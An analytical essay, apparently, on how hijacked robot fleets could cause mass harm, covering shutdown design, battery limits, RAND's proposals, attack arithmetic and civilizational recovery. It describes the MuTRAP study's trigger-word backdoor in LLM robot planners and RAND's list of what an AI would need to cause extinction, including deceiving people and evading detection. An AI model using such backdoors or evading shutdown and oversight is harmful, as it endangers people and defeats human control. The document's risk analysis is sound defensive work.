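Engineers call an immediate power cut a category 0 stop. In a category 1 stop, the robot comes to rest under control before losing power. An earlier version of Agility's Digit robot relied on an external safety controller and fell over if communication with it failed. After these falls, Agility moved the controller on board and adopted the category 1 stop. heise online reports that when someone presses the stop button on the newer version, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling. Agility still kept the Digits it deployed behind barriers, although it wants its next model to work without them.

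A controlled stop is safer in an ordinary accident, but a hijacker may be able to exploit it because a program has to balance the robot until it stops. If that program runs on the computer the attacker controls, he can keep the robot moving. A maker could prevent this by having a separate safety controller cut the power after a few seconds, no matter what the main computer does. The robot might then fall, but in an attack that would usually do less harm than leaving it under the attacker's control.

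### How long the batteries last

Manufacturers' figures give a rough idea of how long three well-known battery-powered robots could keep going if people refused to charge them.

Unitree advertises a battery life of about two hours for the G1. Its battery holds 9 ampere-hours and its charger supplies 5 amperes, so a full charge takes at least 9 / 5 = 1.8 hours. Boston Dynamics says its robot dog, Spot, runs for about 90 minutes in normal use and recharges in about an hour. DJI says the Matrice 4D, a drone that can work from an automatic dock, can fly for up to 54 minutes. The dock charges it from 15% to 95% in 27 minutes.

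| Robot | Run on a full battery | Average run if charging stops without warning | Share of time active with unlimited charging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 | 2 hours | 1 hour | 53% |
| Spot | 1.5 hours | 45 minutes | 60% |
| Matrice 4D | 54 minutes | 27 minutes | 62% |

The third column assumes that the batteries range evenly from empty to full when humans stop charging them. Of 1,000 G1s, 750 would still be running after half an hour, 500 after an hour and none after two. An attacker who can choose the timing would wait until most of the batteries were full, so it is safer to plan for two hours. Heavy loads, cold weather and old batteries would shorten the running time.

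These limits apply to a robot's total movement time. A robot that switches off most of its electronics can keep its charge for days, so an attacker could spread two hours of movement over a week. Owners would have to find and disable the inactive robots as well as the active ones.

A hijacked fleet that can recharge could do about 190 times as much in a month as one that can't. The last column shows the share of time a robot can spend running if it keeps recharging, which is its running time divided by its running and charging time combined. For the G1, that is 2 / (2 + 1.8), or 53%, which comes to about 12.6 hours of movement a day and 380 hours a month. Without charging, the same robot can run for two hours in total.

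The G1 normally needs a person to charge or replace its battery. Spot and the Matrice 4D can return to their docks unaided, and the Chinese maker UBTech says its Walker S2 humanoid can replace its own battery in about three minutes. A robot that runs for two hours on each battery and takes three minutes to swap it would be active 98% of the time, as long as charged batteries were available.

Charging docks and battery stations need electricity, so a person who can reach the circuit breaker can switch them off. This is easy at home but may take much longer at an unattended site, or if the robots are dangerous to approach. An attack that brought down the public electricity supply would also stop the attacker's own robots from recharging, unless they had generators, solar panels or other backup power.

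Some robots don't fit this pattern. Factory arms can run for as long as they have mains power, but they are fixed in place. An electric robotaxi with a range of 300 km could drive around a city for ten hours at an average of 30 km/h.

### When a whole fleet stops by accident

On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco cut off about 130,000 customers and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo had programmed its robotaxis to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. But the cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and so many requests came in at once that the staff fell behind. Some cars waited in the road and added to the traffic jams, and Waymo suspended its service in the area.

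A local power failure disrupted the fleet even though the cars themselves were working. They shared a service that could handle occasional requests but not a whole city's worth.

The incident shows that losing a shared service can bring vehicles to a halt, which is somewhat encouraging for defenders. But the cars stopped because Waymo's software was designed to make them wait in uncertain situations, and an attacker who had replaced that software could have removed that instruction. Stopping a fleet also causes harm, because stationary cars can block streets that ambulances and fire engines need.

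### RAND's proposals and the risk of a universal stop

Vermeer and colleagues at RAND suggest rules that would build shutdown into robots before an attack. Mobile robots would carry receivers for a safe-shutdown signal. A robot that received it would first avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, and then go somewhere safe to wait for repair. Other transmitters would warn robots to stay away from places such as oil refineries. Robots would accept software updates only while at rest and connected by wire to an authorized charging station. The researchers offer these rules as examples and say that implementing them would require careful attention to trade-offs.

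The usefulness of either receiver depends on what it is connected to. If it passes the signal to the robot's main computer, a hijacker who controls that computer can make it ignore the signal. A software change can also remove limits on where drones fly. For years DJI's software kept its drones out of many restricted areas, but in January 2025 the company replaced most of those blocks in the United States with warnings that pilots could dismiss. DJI made this change openly, but someone who controlled a drone's software could do the same.

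Wired-only updates would make it harder to send a malicious update to millions of robots while they are moving around. They wouldn't stop someone who broke into the maker's servers if the charging stations fetched updates from there. The stations themselves can also be vulnerable, as Ecovacs base stations were when they accepted firmware without checking its source. An attacker who exploits a flaw over Bluetooth doesn't need the update system. To block such attacks, RAND proposes a separate ban on wireless reception except from authorized sources, but the ban would have to leave open the channel that human controllers use.

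A universal stop signal would be a target for attackers. Poland's railways have a radio signal that makes trains brake in an emergency. It had no authentication, and in August 2023 someone broadcast it without authorization and stopped more than 20 trains. Nobody was hurt, but an attacker who sent a false stop signal to all robots could halt deliveries, hospital transport and warehouses at the same time, and bring down drones over crowds.

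Good design can limit this risk. The receiver could require a cryptographic signature, with a different key for each maker and region, so that one stolen key would stop only some of the robots. It could also be wired only to cut power, with no way to load software or give other commands. Someone with a stolen key could then cause an outage but couldn't take over the robots.

That simple design conflicts with RAND's wish for a graceful shutdown. A robot that has to steer around people and find a safe place to stop needs working software, and on a hijacked robot the attacker controls that software. Cutting the power is more reliable, but it makes humanoids fall and drones crash. For slow robots on the ground, it seems worth the risk of falls. The choice is harder for drones and robotaxis, because a sudden stop could kill people even when there is no attack.

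### What would make shutdown fail everywhere

Owners could stop most of today's household robots and small humanoids within a few hours by not charging them, and many could stop them sooner by hand or by shutting a door. Ordinary drones can fly for less than an hour. Workers can stop factory arms in minutes by switching off the mains. Robotaxis could take most of a day to run out of power, so police would probably have to block them. Robots that recharge at unattended sites could keep running longest, because someone first has to reach the power supply.

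Adding more stops of the same kind gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose a robot has a software stop button, an operator command and a cloud command, and each has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures were independent, all three would fail once in 1,000 cases. But root access to the main computer can defeat all three, so if that is the usual cause of failure, the chance of all three failing is close to 10%. A hardwired switch or a circuit breaker helps much more than a fourth software command.

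For every shutdown method to fail, the hijacked robots would have to act without a network, recharge without human help, and have no power cutoff outside the attacker's control. They would also have to be too numerous or too dangerous for people to disable by force. No large fleet on sale today appears to meet all of these conditions, but manufacturers have good commercial reasons to develop robots that operate offline and recharge themselves, and are working on both.

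People might also hesitate to use a stop that works. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that an organization can keep the legal authority and physical access to shut a system down, yet find it hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. If robots ran the food warehouses and repaired the power lines, switching them all off could cause shortages and blackouts within days. A city that kept enough trained people and manual equipment to manage without its robots for a while could switch them off early.

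## Mass harm: how much damage hijacked robots could do

An attacker who keeps a fleet running still has to turn that control into harm. The amount depends on how many robots he has, what each one can physically do, whether it can reach people or vital systems, and how long he controls it. As a formula:

Harm = number of robots × share within reach of a target × harm per robot per hour × hours of control

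Suppose an attacker controls 100,000 robots, a tenth of the robots are near people, and each robot near people seriously injures one person every 20 hours on average (0.05 per hour). In two hours they would injure 100,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 2 = 1,000 people. If one factor is close to zero, the total may be small even when the others are large.

The formula assumes that harm adds up at a steady rate. Direct violence would probably slow after the first hour, as people hid or fought back, so the formula tends to overestimate the harm from violence. It can underestimate the harm from attacks on infrastructure, because one blocked road or failed power line can cause failures elsewhere.

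### What each type of robot can do

Researchers have gained root access to both robot vacuums and humanoids, but the two differ greatly in how much damage they can do. One rough measure is kinetic energy, half a robot's mass times the square of its speed. The masses and speeds below are round figures for typical machines.

| Type | Mass and speed | Kinetic energy | Whom it can usually reach |
|---|---|---|---|
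| Robot vacuum | 4 kg at 0.3 m/s | 0.2 joules | People at home, at floor level |
| Small humanoid | 35 kg at 2 m/s | 70 joules | People in laboratories and some workplaces |
| Industrial arm | 50 kg of moving parts at 2 m/s | 100 joules | Workers close to it |
| Camera drone | 2 kg at 15 m/s | 225 joules | Anyone outdoors within its range |
| Car | 2,000 kg at 50 km/h | 190,000 joules | Anyone on or near a street |

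The car has about a million times the energy of the vacuum. If all 32.7 million home cleaning robots shipped in 2025 were vacuums of this size, moving at full speed, their combined energy would equal that of about 30 cars.

A robot's kinetic energy is an incomplete measure of the harm it can do. An industrial arm can keep pressing on someone it has pinned, a lawnmower has blades, and a large battery can catch fire. A humanoid's hands matter more than its weight, because they let it use tools and open doors. Vermeer and colleagues note that a hacked Roomba robot vacuum could do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. They also suggest limiting speed, range of motion and torque for some uses. Halving a robot's top speed cuts its maximum kinetic energy by three-quarters, but a hijacker may be able to remove the limit unless it is built into the hardware.

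### What hijacked robots have done so far

There appears to be no public record of a hijacked civilian robot killing anyone. Security researchers were controlling the humanoids that rushed at a reporter and punched a test dummy, as Qiao and heise described. Hostile hackers have used smaller machines to cause distress. In 2024 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that strangers had taken over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities, shouted racist abuse through them and used one to chase a dog.

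Hacked cars have come closer to causing serious harm. In 2015 the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely slowed a Jeep to a crawl on a highway with a journalist at the wheel. Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), presented at IROS 2026, a large robotics conference, attracted attention because its test involved a knife. The test targeted robots that get their plans from a language model on a central server. With each request, a robot sends the model a soft prompt, a small set of tuned numbers that adapts the model to the robot's job. The attacker can't change the server's model or the robot's hardware, but he supplies some of the data for tuning the soft prompt or gains access to the tuning itself. He then trains the system to produce a harmful plan whenever a certain nonsense word appears in a request.

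The researchers tried this on seven language models, usually with 10% of the training data poisoned. When a request contained the trigger word, the models scored between 97.3% and 100% on producing the harmful steps. Without it, they almost always planned normally. In a household simulator, the tampered models did about as well on ordinary tasks as clean ones, so an owner would have had little reason to suspect tampering.

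An attacker might want many trigger words, so that no single one draws attention. But with ten triggers picked by hand, an unrelated word in the same place set off the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time, which would soon expose the attack. Al Nahian and colleagues reduced this to 2.5% by having a program choose the triggers. They left testing defenses to future work.

Finally, they ran a tampered planner on a real robot. When a request to serve an apple included the trigger word, the planner planned to pick up a toy knife and cut a toy hand.

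The robot was an industrial arm on a wheeled base, although Koetsier (2026), in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*, presents the work as a warning about humanoids. The nearly 100% success rate that Koetsier reports across robot models is for written plans from language models, and the paper gives no success rate for physical attacks. The paper does provide good evidence that tampering with training data can make a robot plan to injure someone. A supplier could spread the fault to a whole fleet by giving every robot the same soft prompt, but each robot would still need to receive the trigger and have a victim within reach.

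### The arithmetic of direct violence

About 8.2 billion people are alive. If one million hijacked robots each killed one person, about 0.012% of humanity would die. That would be one of the worst attacks in history, but a catastrophe, as defined earlier, means at least 820 million deaths. To cause that many, each robot would have to kill an average of 820 people.

A humanoid with a two-hour battery and no way to recharge would have to kill someone every nine seconds until it stopped. If it could recharge freely, it could move for about 380 hours in a month and would have to kill someone every 28 minutes of that time, while people hid from it and tried to destroy it.

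A larger fleet lowers the number of deaths each robot would have to cause, but not by enough. With the 1.2 million humanoids that Bank of America forecasts will ship in 2030, the highest forecast mentioned earlier, each robot would still have to cause about 680 deaths. With 100 million robots, the figure falls to about eight, but vacuums are the only robots that exist in numbers close to that.

Vehicles can kill more people at once. In 2016 a man drove a heavy truck through a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, in one of the deadliest attacks of its kind. Killing 820 million people would take about 9.5 million such attacks, and people would stop gathering in the streets after the first few.

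### Drones built to kill

The war in Ukraine provides a check on these figures, because both armies use many drones designed to kill. Short-range drones killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635 between February 2022 and April 2025, according to UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025). The toll then rose quickly, and UN News' *Ukraine* (2026) reports that these drones killed at least 580 civilians and injured 3,000 in 2025 as a whole.

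In June 2026 they killed 89 civilians and injured 588, a monthly record at the time. People near the front told UN monitors that they felt hunted while shopping, cycling or walking their dogs, according to UN News' *‘Hunted’ by drones* (2026). In July they killed 111 and wounded 710, according to UN figures cited in Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026). By October the monthly toll had fallen to 68 killed and 380 injured, according to 14ymedio's *Las víctimas civiles de la guerra en Ucrania aumentaron un 95%* (2026).

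To kill 820 million people in a year, drones would have to kill about 600,000 times as many people per month as they did in July. The July figure includes only civilian deaths the UN could verify, and drones also kill many soldiers. Short-range drones also operate mostly near the front, and a campaign designed to kill as many civilians as possible would be deadlier. But these factors don't come close to explaining a 600,000-fold difference.

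Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, thinks sheer numbers could make drones far more destructive. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, he argues that armed, fully autonomous drone swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction. He means groups of armed drones that work together, move on their own and choose their own targets.

His first reason is that a swarm can grow until it passes any casualty threshold. Intel flew 100 drones together in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018, and he says 2,018 drones carrying bombs could certainly cause mass casualties. His second reason is that a large swarm would be too complex for people to control, and its software couldn't reliably tell soldiers from civilians. *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, START's announcement of a talk he gave, compares the possible effects to those of chemical weapons, non-contagious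 biological weapons and perhaps low-yield nuclear weapons.

Kallenborn concedes that the damage would depend on defenses, which could be as simple as nets, and that there are few real cases to judge by. The closest case he found was a 2018 attack by ten crude drones on a Russian base in Syria. The two sides gave conflicting accounts of the damage, and both had reason to lie.

Part of the dispute is over the term "weapons of mass destruction", which some specialists reject because it is vague and open to political abuse. One review found 20 definitions in use within the US government alone. These specialists may prefer "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons", a list that excludes a swarm with ordinary explosives, however many people it kills. An article in War on the Rocks defends the older term as the only useful framework for deciding whether a new technology needs similar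 treatment.

Others disagree about how indiscriminate the weapons would be. Kallenborn reports that Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, believes autonomous weapons may one day cause fewer civilian casualties than human soldiers do. By contrast, Weber (2023), in *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence*, accuses armed forces and the arms industry of playing down the dangers by presenting such weapons as precise and clean. Even if Arkin is right, an attacker who hijacked a swarm to kill civilians could use better target recognition to find them.

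Kallenborn's scaling argument works for thresholds in the thousands, but it works for "any" threshold only if the attacker can get any number of drones. At one death per drone, a catastrophe would take 820 million armed drones, over a thousand times the number on the American register in 2024. Hijacked civilian drones would also be unarmed. Someone would have to arm them one by one, which would give up the main advantage of taking over a fleet remotely.

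### A port in flames and a city in gridlock

Direct violence by hijacked robots would fall far short of a catastrophe, so they could cause one only indirectly. They might damage systems that people need to survive, give an attacker access to more powerful weapons, or start a war.

Vermeer and colleagues describe an attack on two neighboring Californian ports, in which hijacked robots and vehicles set off explosions at fuel stores and block the routes emergency services would use. They estimate that about one million people living or working in the area could be exposed to blast, fire or hazardous chemicals. The attack would also disrupt one-third of America's container shipping capacity and a significant part of its oil refining.

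Not everyone exposed to an attack would die. The 2020 explosion in the port of Beirut devastated a densely populated part of the city but killed just over 200 people. Even if all one million people in RAND's scenario died, the toll would be 0.012% of humanity, and it would take 820 such attacks to reach the threshold. The scenario also requires large amounts of explosives, which attackers couldn't obtain through a software update.

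The loss of shipping could affect many more people than the fire. In 2002 a labor dispute closed ports along the American West Coast for ten days. The closure was expensive but didn't cause a famine, because goods could wait, take other routes or come from stock. A closure of many months would be harder to absorb, though the country would still have two-thirds of its container capacity.

The best quantitative study of indirect harm concerns cars. Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, modeled what would happen if hackers stopped many cars in Manhattan at the same moment. Two stopped cars block a two-lane road if they are so close together that no other car can weave between them. The model sets this distance at 14 meters between their centers. On a one-kilometer stretch, two randomly placed cars in neighboring lanes are that close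 about 2.8% of the time. With six stopped cars in each lane there are 36 such pairs, so:

P(road blocked) = 1 − (1 − 0.028)^36 = about 64%

A third lane would lower this to about 15%, because three cars would have to line up.

Vivek and colleagues then applied the full version of this formula to Manhattan's street map. At about 13 stopped cars per kilometer of lane, or about 10% of the cars the streets can hold, the network broke into separate pieces and access to hospitals and fire stations fell sharply. Each of the four largest carmakers accounted for roughly 10% of registered vehicles in New York State. The researchers estimate that hacking one of these carmakers during rush hour would have an over 40% chance of splitting the city, and hacking two would have an over 95% chance.

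Those probabilities are likely too high for the time, because they count all of a maker's cars as hackable, and many older cars had no internet connection. The main result also covers only the immediate aftermath. Drivers can push stalled cars aside and crews can tow them, though blocked roads also slow tow trucks. The study suggests dividing connected cars among separate networks to reduce the risk. If 20 networks each served 5% of the connected cars, hacking any one of them would have less than a 10% chance of splitting the city.

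Vivek and colleagues don't estimate deaths. For a generous upper figure, suppose gridlock in every city on Earth doubled worldwide deaths for a week. About 170,000 people die on an ordinary day, so about 1.2 million more people would die, or 0.015% of humanity.

### What would make a disaster global

To kill 820 million people within a year, an attack would have to cause about 13 times as many deaths as normally occur worldwide in that time. It would have to cover many countries, because even a very severe local disaster would kill too few people. For example, if a long blackout killed half the people in a country of 340 million, the toll would be 170 million, about a fifth of the threshold.

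It would also have to hit them at roughly the same time, because undamaged regions send help. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack on food and power supplies kills 2% of a region's people if outside help arrives and 20% if it doesn't. Attacking regions with 5% of the world's population, while the rest of the world helps, would kill 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1% of humanity. Attacking regions with half the world's population at once, so that nobody has help to spare, would kill 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, which is a hundred times as many deaths from an attack on ten times as many people.

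Ukraine shows how much a country can withstand when others help it. Russia attacked Ukraine's energy system almost daily in the first quarter of 2026. The attacks damaged the power grid in at least 17 regions and left millions of people with electricity for only a few hours a day, according to Humanity & Inclusion's *Report on the use of Explosive Weapons in Populated Areas* (2026). Yet the UN had counted 17,994 civilians killed by all weapons from February 2022 through October 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *At least 372 civilians killed in Russian attacks on Ukraine in Oct* (2026). That is less than 0.05% of the prewar population. The true number is certainly higher, and the count leaves out people who died of cold or for lack of medical care. Ukraine has also been able to import electricity, equipment and fuel from countries that weren't under attack.

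A worldwide robot attack would be difficult because the attacker would usually need to hijack several fleets at the same time, and the flaws in all of them would have to stay unfixed until then. Humanoids could become an exception, because Chinese companies ship 97% of them. Chinese authorities, or someone who broke into several of these companies, might reach fleets in many countries at once.

The third obstacle is duration, because an attack on food supplies has to outlast the stocks in homes and shops while defenders are retaking the robots. But physical damage can last longer than the attacker's control. A robot that wrecks a large transformer in its first hour may leave a city short of power for months.

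A war could kill enough people even if the robots stopped working. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill over two billion people, mostly through famine, and one between the United States and Russia over five billion. A robot attack might start such a war if one nuclear power blamed another for it. A few thousand robots might be enough, since the nuclear weapons would cause nearly all the deaths. But leaders would have to misjudge who was responsible or choose to escalate anyway, and no one has published an estimate of how likely that is.

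Biological weapons could also kill on this scale, because a contagious disease spreads without the attacker's help. Hijacked robots could provide labor for such an attack, but the attacker would also need the pathogen and the expertise, and most of the danger would come from the pathogen.

### Would an attacker need robots at all?

Power grids, pipelines and ports already run on software, so a capable attacker could attack that software directly, without hijacking any robots. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by operating the grid's own controls. In 2017 the NotPetya malware halted work at 17 of the shipping company Maersk's 76 port terminals, according to the journalist Andy Greenberg. It disrupted shipping in several countries.

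Robots also have drawbacks for an attacker, because they run out of power, people can see them, and most can't reach anything important. Someone skilled enough to take over several fleets could probably break into some infrastructure software too, and a single control room may operate equipment that a thousand robots couldn't reach.

Hijacked robots could make a software attack more damaging by hindering recovery. In 2015, Ukrainian crews restored power within hours after a cyberattack by going to the substations and switching equipment back on by hand. Robots might injure those crews, block their way or break the equipment, extending an outage from hours to months. They could also reach machines that have no network connection. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), an assessment of Unitree's G1, warns that a hijacked humanoid could serve as a platform for compromising other systems,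 so a robot might help with a software attack without touching anyone.

Cars make the strongest case that hijacked robots could do damage that other cyberattacks could not. An attacker who turned off a city's traffic lights would slow traffic, but most drivers could still get through. Thousands of hijacked cars stopped across the lanes would physically block the roads. An AI system acting against human interests might also need robots to keep its own computers working if it harmed the people who run power stations and data centers.

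These arguments show that robots could make an infrastructure attack worse, but not how much worse. An estimate of the danger from robots should count only the risk they add. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe with software alone and a 6% chance if he also controls a robot fleet. The robots add one percentage point, so attributing the full 6% to them would overstate their contribution sixfold.

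Hijacking today's robots would probably add little damage, because few of them both work near vital equipment and have the strength or dexterity to damage it. The added damage would grow if robots took over maintaining that equipment. Vermeer and colleagues warn that trained people might then be scarce after an attack, because robots had been doing their jobs. An attacker could use the same fleet to damage the power grid and disable its repair workforce.

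## Recovery: when a disaster becomes permanent

A robot attack could kill a tenth of humanity and still leave more than seven billion people to rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that recovery doesn't have to bring back today's institutions or technologies, only enough capacity for a viable future. Recovery therefore fails if everyone dies or if the survivors never regain that capacity.

### Why people have usually rebuilt

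The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people within about five years. The population took more than a century to return to its earlier level, but farming, trade and government continued. Poland lost about a sixth of its people in the Second World War, and German forces left most of Warsaw in ruins, yet Poles rebuilt the city.

Neither case is a perfect guide. Most medieval Europeans grew food close to home and didn't depend on electricity, and in 1945 much of the world still had working industry. Some societies have collapsed for good. But people and knowledge are now spread so widely that an attacker would have to prevent recovery almost everywhere. If robots wrecked one country's transformers, engineers elsewhere would still know how to build new ones.

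### What recovery requires

| Requirement | What would probably survive | What would have to stay broken |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors | Billions of people on every inhabited continent | Survival and births, until too few people remain |
| Food | Land, seeds, animals and farming knowledge | Harvests, or the transport of food to people |
| Energy | Wood, some power plants, local solar and wind power | Electricity grids and fuel supplies |
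| Repair skills | Technicians, retired workers and manuals | The training of new workers |
| Coordination | Local governments and some radios | Communication and cooperation between regions |

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), a modeling study of collapse and recovery, describes recovery by how much knowledge, technology and resources survive and how long rebuilding takes. People can improve both in advance. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in the Norwegian Arctic, for example, holds over a million seed samples that survivors could use to restart farming.

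Food is the most urgent requirement. The world stores only a few months of food, which would probably run out before people restored industry, according to *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021). *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) reports that large transformers alone take 12 to 24 months to make.

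Moersdorf and colleagues also estimated how far crop yields would fall after a worldwide loss of electricity. They fitted a statistical model to maps of crop yields, climate, and the use of fertilizer, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, then removed the industrial inputs. In the first year, with the remaining stocks rationed, yields of corn, rice, soybeans and wheat would fall by 15% to 37%, depending on the crop. Once the stocks ran out, yields would be 35% to 48% below normal. Parts of Europe, the Americas and Asia could lose up to 75%, while most African countries would lose less. The researchers had no suitable data on improved crop varieties, so they think the model underestimates the losses.

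The world could lose half its harvest without half of humanity starving, because farm animals eat much of today's corn and soy. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate pre-industrial yields at about 1.3 tons of dry food per hectare a year and conclude that this could feed everyone. A rough calculation supports this conclusion. At that yield, the world's 1.5 billion or so hectares of cropland would produce about 1.95 billion tons a year. A person eating 2,100 kilocalories a day needs roughly 0.19 tons of dry food a year, so 8.2 billion people would need about 1.6 billion tons. That leaves a thin margin of about a fifth of the harvest for seed, pests, spoilage and working animals.

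Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues (2016) are more optimistic. In *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, they conclude that non-industrial methods could feed everyone several times over. The harder problem is getting the food to people in cities. They suggest sailing ships, animal-drawn carts, and a shortwave radio network to tell people what to do. They acknowledge that many of these ideas are untested and that probably only thousands of people know about them.

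The disaster would be worse if the attack also started a nuclear war that darkened the sky. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) reviews food supplies for disasters that disable industry and disasters that block sunlight. Crop yields could fall by up to about 90% if particles block the sunlight, according to *Resilient foods*, a summary of that review. *Feeding everyone if the sun is obscured and industry is disabled* argues that, with some preparation, people could survive even both disasters together by eating fish, cold-tolerant crops, mushrooms grown on dead trees and nutrients extracted from leaves.

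Denkenberger and ALLFED, an organization that promotes preparation for such disasters, produced most of this research, so agreement between the papers is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be. The papers show that enough food could exist, but it is much less certain that frightened governments would share it.

Denkenberger and colleagues think a loss of industry is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but they give three reasons why civilization might not recover. People have already used up the most accessible fossil fuels and minerals (though landfills contain metals), the climate may be less stable than it has been for the last 10,000 years, and survivors might permanently lose technical knowledge. Hijacked robots would have little effect on the first two. To cause the third, they would have to eliminate an enormous number of books, computers and skilled workers,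 or cut survivors off from them.

### How few survivors are too few?

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause human extinction?*, Luisa Rodriguez examines whether each of three disasters would lead to extinction within about a generation. She defines collapse as nearly all the world's food, water, power, transport, communication and government systems not working for over six months.

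| Deaths in the disaster | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
| 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage, severe climate change | "Very unlikely" |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage, temporary climate change | "Fairly unlikely" |

Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not as the number of survivors falls from 80,000 to 8,000. She puts the minimum needed to repopulate the Earth at 100 to 1,000 people. Her estimates rely heavily on what she calls the grace period, when survivors can live on leftover supplies while they learn to farm, fish or hunt. In the mildest case she expects it to last between a year and a decade.

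Her other main reason is that survivors would live in many separate groups. Suppose eight million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With eight groups of a million each, the chance is 0.99^8, or about 92%, although Rodriguez finds it implausible that a group that large would be so likely to die out.

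As evidence on the other side, Rodriguez describes well-equipped European expeditions that died out in places where local people lived comfortably, because the explorers didn't know how to find food there. But she replies that between one and two billion people are probably subsistence farmers, many of whom could keep going without industry.

Humanity could also survive but suffer appalling losses. Rodriguez doubts that the mildest of the three disasters would cause the world's systems to collapse, though some of the experts she cites disagree. If they did collapse, she expects only "several tens of millions" of the four billion survivors to live on indefinitely.

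Rodriguez calls her work a first step. She spent only five to ten hours on how people would survive the first years without modern systems, and relied on popular books, newspaper articles and interviews. She also doesn't consider the chance that survivors might never regain modern technology. Her analysis therefore gives a reason to doubt that humans would go extinct, but much less reason to doubt that they could permanently lose modern technology.

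### RAND's attempt to find an extinction scenario

In 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the project and is the first author of *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove this. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try.

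The team examined three possible means:

- **Nuclear war.** They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with the world's 12,000 or so warheads. People are too numerous and too dispersed, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.
- **Disease.** They couldn't rule it out. Even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, so an AI would have to use several pathogens and then reach the communities that had isolated themselves.
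- **Deliberate heating of the planet.** They judged this a true extinction threat, because industry could make enough of certain very powerful greenhouse gases to leave nowhere habitable. How an AI would bring this about was unclear.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's list of what an AI would need in any of the three scenarios. It would have to aim for human extinction, gain control of key physical systems, operate without human maintainers, and persuade or deceive people well enough to get their help and avoid detection. The team concluded that an AI lacking any of the four would fail.

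Robots matter most to the third capability, because they would have to replace the human maintainers. According to the study, the infrastructure AI runs on today would almost certainly shut down if a pandemic killed enough people. In the disease scenario, an AI would also need either generally capable robots or human helpers to prepare and spread the pathogen.

Vermeer's team deliberately excluded outcomes short of extinction, so their study doesn't settle whether recovery could fail. But they warn that the survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, and that an attacker could combine methods.

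The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on extinction risk, objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI wouldn't need to kill everyone directly, because it could take control first and kill the rest later. The group points out that the Netherlands, with nine million people, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150, about 0.01% of the population.

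That is a good argument against measuring danger by deaths alone. But the German occupation that followed relied on soldiers, officials and Dutch cooperation, and Allied armies ended it within five years. An attacker who used a hijacked fleet to frighten a country into surrender would still have to hold that country indefinitely to prevent recovery.

### If robots did the repairs

Vermeer and colleagues warn in a single sentence of their port scenario that trained workers might be scarce, but they give no evidence. The warning still matters because robots could obstruct recovery this way even after they have stopped moving.

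Suppose robots have taken over most repairs to power lines, water pumps and farm machines. Companies no longer train people for these jobs, experienced workers retire, and manufacturers redesign the equipment so only robots can easily service it. Then someone hijacks a large fleet. Vermeer and colleagues expect an attack like the one they describe to destroy trust in robots, so owners might keep even unaffected ones switched off until investigators find the flaw. The country now has broken equipment, few people who can fix it, and a few months of food.

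If each skilled worker can train three replacements in a year, the skilled workforce quadruples annually. A country starting with 10% of the skilled workers it needs would have enough after about 20 months, and one starting with 1% would have enough after about 40 months. In either case, the food would run out first unless the remaining workers quickly restored the most important systems or other countries sent help.

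Skills can disappear even in a working society. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the government had lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads. It had kept few records of the original process, and almost all the experts had retired or left. Relearning the process delayed a warhead program by at least a year and cost tens of millions of dollars, even though the people doing it had electricity, laboratories and enough to eat.

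Most repair skills are far more common than that one, and they would take decades to disappear. If careers last 40 years and workers' ages are evenly spread, a trade that stops training people loses about 2.5% of its original workforce each year. Half would still be working after 20 years, and many retired workers could still teach. Robots could push people out of work sooner, but displaced workers wouldn't lose their skills right away.

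The loss of skills would also have to be worldwide, because countries that automated later would still have trained people who could repair equipment and teach others. A shortage of skills could delay recovery by years and greatly increase the death toll, but the failure would be permanent only if something kept people from relearning the work.

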